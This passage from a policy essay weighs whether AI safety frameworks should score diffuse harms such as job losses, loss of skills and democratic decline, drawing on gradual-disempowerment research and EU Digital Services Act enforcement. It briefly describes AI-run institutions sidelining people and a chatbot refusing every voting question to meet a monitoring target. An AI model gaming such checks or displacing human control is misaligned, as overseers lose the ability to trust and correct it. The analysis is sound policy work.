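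But diffuse harms rarely consist only of tiny losses. The average fall of half a point in case C could result from 1.9 million people losing 0.3 points and 100,000 people losing 4.3 points, perhaps because they also lost their homes or marriages. The total loss would be 1 million WELLBYs, but the 100,000 would account for only 430,000 of it, which is less than the 560,000 in case A. On these figures, C is worse than A only if the assessor counts the milder losses. If the job losses also caused more than 2,000 early deaths, C would be worse even without them.

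Some people in Case B also suffer severe harm. If the government jailed, beat or ruined one citizen in 10,000, that would be 5,000 people. Assessors should report the number of people who suffer a severe loss alongside the total, because an average can hide them. Readers who disagree about the headache and football match examples could then at least agree on that part of the harm.

Jones's case is also unusual because rescuers know who he is. Someone assessing an AI model before its release doesn't know who would die in an attack or which workers would fall ill after losing their jobs. If the attack in case A struck at random in a country of 50 million, each citizen would have faced a 1 in 25,000 risk of death. In case C, the estimates of early deaths imply a risk of about 1 in 380 to 1 in 55 for each displaced worker. Some philosophers judge a policy by the risk it imposes on each person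 beforehand, and others by what happens to the people it ends up harming. On either approach, the attack's victims have no special claim to attention merely because they can be identified afterwards.

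## Whether safety frameworks should act on diffuse harm, and who would be responsible

A high severity score doesn't settle who should act. An asteroid strike would be at the top of any severity scale, but nobody expects an AI company to prevent one. The argument for adding diffuse harm to AI safety frameworks therefore needs four premises:

1. Diffuse harm can be as severe as the catastrophes that frameworks already cover.
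2. AI contributes to it.
3. AI developers can reduce it.
4. Scoring it would change what developers do.

The evidence gets weaker down the list.

### Can slow harm be as bad as a catastrophe?

Slow harm can easily meet the casualty thresholds in current laws, as the estimated early deaths in case C do. A much bolder claim is that slow harm could be as bad as human extinction.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for this claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose influence over its economy, culture and governments even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They say the economy, culture and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, consumer spending accounts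 for about 70%, and governments depend on taxpayers and officials. Even a cruel government has had to keep most of its population alive and working.

If AI does most work better and more cheaply, this dependence ends. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and AI-run security services could stop a protest before it began. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, so people who lose influence in the economy also lose it in politics and culture. GDP might grow throughout. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less control over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

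*Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, compares a state that lives on AI revenue to countries that live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. The comparison supports the claim that this kind of revenue can lead a state to neglect its citizens, but not that it must. Norway, for example, already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, objects that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth, because the profits from AI would go to the people who own the capital. Consumers with money would still decide which films and ideas succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to protect their own power, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. The notes conclude that the convincing versions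 of the scenario involve either *misalignment* (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) or an extreme concentration of power. Their guess is that everyone losing power without misalignment is about ten times less likely than either.

This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a separate route to extinction, but a much weaker reason to think that slow harm is mild. If a small elite owned nearly everything and no longer needed anyone else, most people would have suffered enormous diffuse harm, even though some humans remained in charge.

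In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit replies to critics who expect one social system to fix the problem in another. They trust states to regulate the economy, culture to restrain states, and economic power to shape culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems would be relying less on people at the same time. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for money while it no longer needed their taxes.

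*Why do we need social singularity?* also criticises the scenario because feedback in it only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People have organised against technologies before and changed how others used them. Opposition could well slow or reverse the process, but people can only oppose a decline they notice, so this objection strengthens the case for measuring it.

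The notes suggest postponing most work on gradual disempowerment, because society will understand it better as it develops and will have more powerful AI to help. This is a sensible reason to delay expensive remedies, but not to delay measurement, because nobody in 2036 will be able to test how well officials could check an AI system's decisions in 2026.

### What one developer can change

There is reasonable evidence that AI contributes to diffuse harm in hiring and to the loss of skills, but little evidence that it contributes to the decline of whole democracies. Even where AI clearly contributes, the developer may have little control over the result.

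Some harms depend on how a company designs its product. In the Turkish school experiment, a chatbot that gave hints largely avoided the loss of skill caused by one that gave answers. A company can also correct wrong polling dates within hours.

*The Human Utility Factor* (2026), drawing on a review of 32 governance instruments, found that none sets a numerical limit on total labour displacement. It explains that displacement arises from many uses of AI in one labour market, each of which may comply with every rule. Inspecting each use separately could therefore miss the harm. For gradual loss of control, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work must happen downstream of the developer, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

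Even researchers who want AI safety to prioritise AI's effects on work mostly recommend collective measures. Hazra and colleagues call for support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI models, and better detection of AI-generated content. A developer could pay royalties or label its output, but it can't run public unemployment services.

Still, a developer may be able to reduce a harm it can't stop. Suppose AI causes 500,000 of the 2 million job losses in case C, and one company's models account for 30% of those. If the company withdrew its models and nine in ten customers switched to a rival, it would prevent 15,000 job losses. That is only 3% of the losses caused by AI, but at $50,000 per job it would prevent $750 million in lost wages, not far below the $1 billion threshold for property losses in California's law.

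Developers also have information that nobody else has. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models. It argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while still nominally doing the job. Outsiders would struggle to detect this without developers' usage records.

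The most doubtful premise is that a score would change a developer's behaviour, because competition weakens commitments even on catastrophic risks. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain the company's reasoning that less careful developers might take the lead if it stopped while others continued. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which would trigger burdensome safeguards. A developer could even more easily avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold for damage to democracy, because the evidence is always open to argument.

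### The case for a narrow scope

A safety framework has to influence a decision that a few busy people make shortly before a release. A board that spends four hours on that decision can give an hour each to four risks, or ten minutes each to the 24 risks in the Delphi survey. If the extra risks are vague, the board may spend its time on whichever is in the news.

Safety teams also lack the tools to fix many diffuse harms. *Astra* (2026), a proposed AI safety framework, counts cognitive atrophy, labour disruption and digital addiction among the gravest threats from AI but leaves them out, calling them "ill-defined, systemic" and impossible to solve "through technical iteration alone". A team can retrain and retest a model that helps people make a pathogen, but there is no equivalent procedure for a model that reduces demand for accountants.

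Scoring political harm raises a question of legitimacy, because an AI company would have to decide whether a government's court reforms count as democratic erosion. Nobody elected the company, and it may be hoping for a contract from that government. If it restricted its product in response to the reforms, many citizens would reasonably see this as foreign interference.

The greatest danger of adding a threshold for diffuse harm may be that it weakens the existing thresholds. Unemployment rises in every recession, so a rule that blocked releases whenever it rose would often do so when AI was not the cause. Managers would learn to waive the rule when the cause was unclear, and after doing so several times, they might find it easier to waive the threshold for biological weapons, where one mistake could kill millions.

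Assigning diffuse harms to a different team on a different schedule partly solves the problem of attention. This works only if those harms stay out of most release decisions, so anyone who proposes it accepts much of the case for a narrow framework.

Companies already make political choices, which weakens the argument about legitimacy. They decide how a chatbot describes a disputed election and whether it recommends a candidate. A company that leaves political effects out of its safety framework still makes these choices, though they may be harder to see. A company could also publish its chatbot's error rates on voting questions without passing judgement on any government.

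Rivals can weaken one company's restraint on catastrophic harms as well as diffuse ones, because an attacker whom one chatbot refuses can try another. But only a few models may be able to help with an advanced weapon, while many can draft a letter or summarise a contract, so restraint by one company usually does less to protect jobs than to prevent attacks with advanced weapons.

A modest alternative is to let companies exclude a harm if they explain why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on this, and gave one framework 10% because it left out loss of control and automated AI research without justification. As justification, the paper would accept evidence from the academic literature, published analysis of how the harm might occur, or the judgement of named outside experts. Applying the same test to diffuse harm would take little work and would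 help distinguish harms a company can't affect from harms it hasn't examined.

The case for narrow frameworks is persuasive against blocking a release based on unemployment or a democracy index, but much less so against requiring developers to measure and disclose effects that only they can observe.

### The European precedent

The European Union already requires some companies to assess diffuse harm. Articles 34 and 35 of its Digital Services Act apply to the largest online platforms and search engines, those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must assess risks from how they build their services and how people use them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining systemic risk*). These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, with no minimum death toll or financial loss.

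Companies must consider how severe and likely each risk is at least once a year, and before they launch features that could critically affect it. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to address the risks, and independent auditors check their compliance. The Act doesn't prescribe a common severity scale, so each company can choose its own, and their reports may not be comparable.

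The published assessments cover topics including illegal content, children's safety and freedom of expression. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, built a library that AI assistants can search to help people find patterns in the documents. Publishing a report therefore doesn't guarantee that voters, or even most researchers, can use it. Audits have limits too, because a company can comply with the Act without improving public debate.

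Regulators have begun to challenge the contents of the assessments. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), Meta failed to properly assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. Millions of them had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission also preliminarily found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual assessments. This is evidence against the premise that assessing a harm is enough to change a company's behavior.

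Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened the investigation in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary view.

This case shows that regulators can pursue diffuse harm, which California's single-incident rule would probably exclude. But fraud is easier to prove than damage to civic discourse, because victims can show what they lost and banks keep records. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the campaign group CCDH, also concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor access to data, not for inadequate assessment of political harm.

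The Digital Services Act still covers elections. In December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled risks to Romania's presidential election. More recently, it announced a consultation on how platforms should deal with generative AI and more sophisticated manipulation (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*).

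The precedent now applies to a chatbot. Peers reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. The obligations begin four months after a company is notified, so OpenAI's first assessment should be due around the end of 2026. The public may not see it until early 2028 if the delay is similar to that of the first platforms, which completed assessments in 2023 and published them in late 2024.

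### Four ways to act on a score

| Design | Who measures | Who must act | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release threshold | The developer, before launch | The developer | Choose easy tests, or split one release into many small updates |
| Monitoring with agreed triggers | The developer and outside testers | The developer, by a fixed deadline | Refuse difficult questions, or treat testers differently from users |
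| Industry-wide indicator | A public body, with data from companies | Government, or companies that owe a levy or other duty | Reclassify jobs or AI use, or lobby to change the definition |
| National register | Government departments | The department responsible for the risk | Choose a flattering baseline, or describe the risk without scoring it |

A **release threshold** works best when a test can detect the danger before anyone uses the model. Tests can mislead even for much simpler systems. *AI as normal technology* describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A laboratory test is unlikely to do better at predicting a model's effect on a country's courts. Developers could also exploit a limit that applies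 to each release separately. If each update is allowed to shift opinion by up to 1 point, ten updates of 0.9 points would all pass.

**Monitoring after release** suits harms that a developer can correct quickly. Suppose outside testers put 2,000 randomly chosen voting questions to a chatbot each week before an election. The company agrees in advance that if more than 3% of answers could mislead someone into missing the vote, it will start sending users to the official election website within 48 hours. At the 5.9% rate Gardner reported for October, testers would find about 118 such answers a week. The margin of error would be about one percentage point, so the company couldn't plausibly blame chance for a result that far above 3%.

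The company could still meet the target by making the chatbot refuse every voting question, so testers would have to count refusals too. They would also need to use ordinary accounts that the company can't easily recognise as theirs. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", and the same concern would apply to any trigger that only the developer measured.

An industry-wide indicator is better for tracking job losses because no company can see the whole labour market. A statistics office could combine payroll records with data on AI use and compare hiring in occupations that are exposed to AI with hiring in those that are not. If the gap widened by an agreed amount for a year, the government could automatically extend unemployment benefits or fund retraining.

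The proof of cause that the indicator needs depends on what it triggers. Someone who has lost a job needs help whether the cause was AI or high interest rates, so paying benefits doesn't require knowing precisely how much of the harm is attributable to AI, but fining a developer does. A tax on AI use, which *Position* proposes, falls between the two because it can fund support without establishing who caused each loss. *Position* argues that governments should pass such a tax early, while they still depend enough on workers to want it.

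Kulveit and colleagues suggest other indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. AI's share of GDP could reveal a large change in who does the work, but it wouldn't show whether people still controlled that work. Legislative complexity is a weaker measure, since tax law was incomprehensible to most citizens long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and using any indicator would require an answer.

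An entry in a national register would give one department responsibility for a harm that crosses several, such as a decline in officials' ability to check automated decisions. It wouldn't oblige companies to do anything. If officials left the risk unscored, as in the British *Chronic Risks Analysis*, it would also be hard to know when it had become bad enough to require action.

Many governments would first have to build the capacity to track diffuse harm. The World Internet Conference recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment for widespread harms that accumulate gradually, and safeguards before deployment for urgent harms that are hard to reverse. It sets no numerical thresholds for either. Its assessment of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Countries that can't yet collect reports of accidents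 will find it even harder to track a gradual decline, because it doesn't happen on a specific date.

### Resilience and responsibility

All four designs try to detect harm and then limit it. Another approach is to make society better able to withstand it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They see AI as a transformative technology, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning models and restricting access to them won't be enough.

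Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. In case B, reform could mean giving an auditor a budget that ministers can't cut and training judges to question AI-generated evidence. In case C, it could mean health insurance and pensions that workers keep when a job ends. These measures would help whether or not AI had caused the damage, so governments could start before researchers agreed on how much of it AI caused.

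Resilience also has weaknesses. Institutions take years to reform, and a government that is weakening the courts won't protect them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Developers might also treat resilience as a reason to leave the work to others. Saeri and colleagues describe a moral hazard, in which the people most vulnerable to AI risks aren't those best placed to reduce them. Assigning duties according to what each party controls could limit this. Developers could correct their products, publish error rates and give researchers access to usage data. Organisations that adopt AI could support the workers it displaces and keep enough skilled staff to check it. Governments could maintain the national indicators and pay for help that no employer provides. A developer can't protect a country's courts, but it can tell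 public auditors which agencies use its models to draft decisions, so the auditors know where to look.
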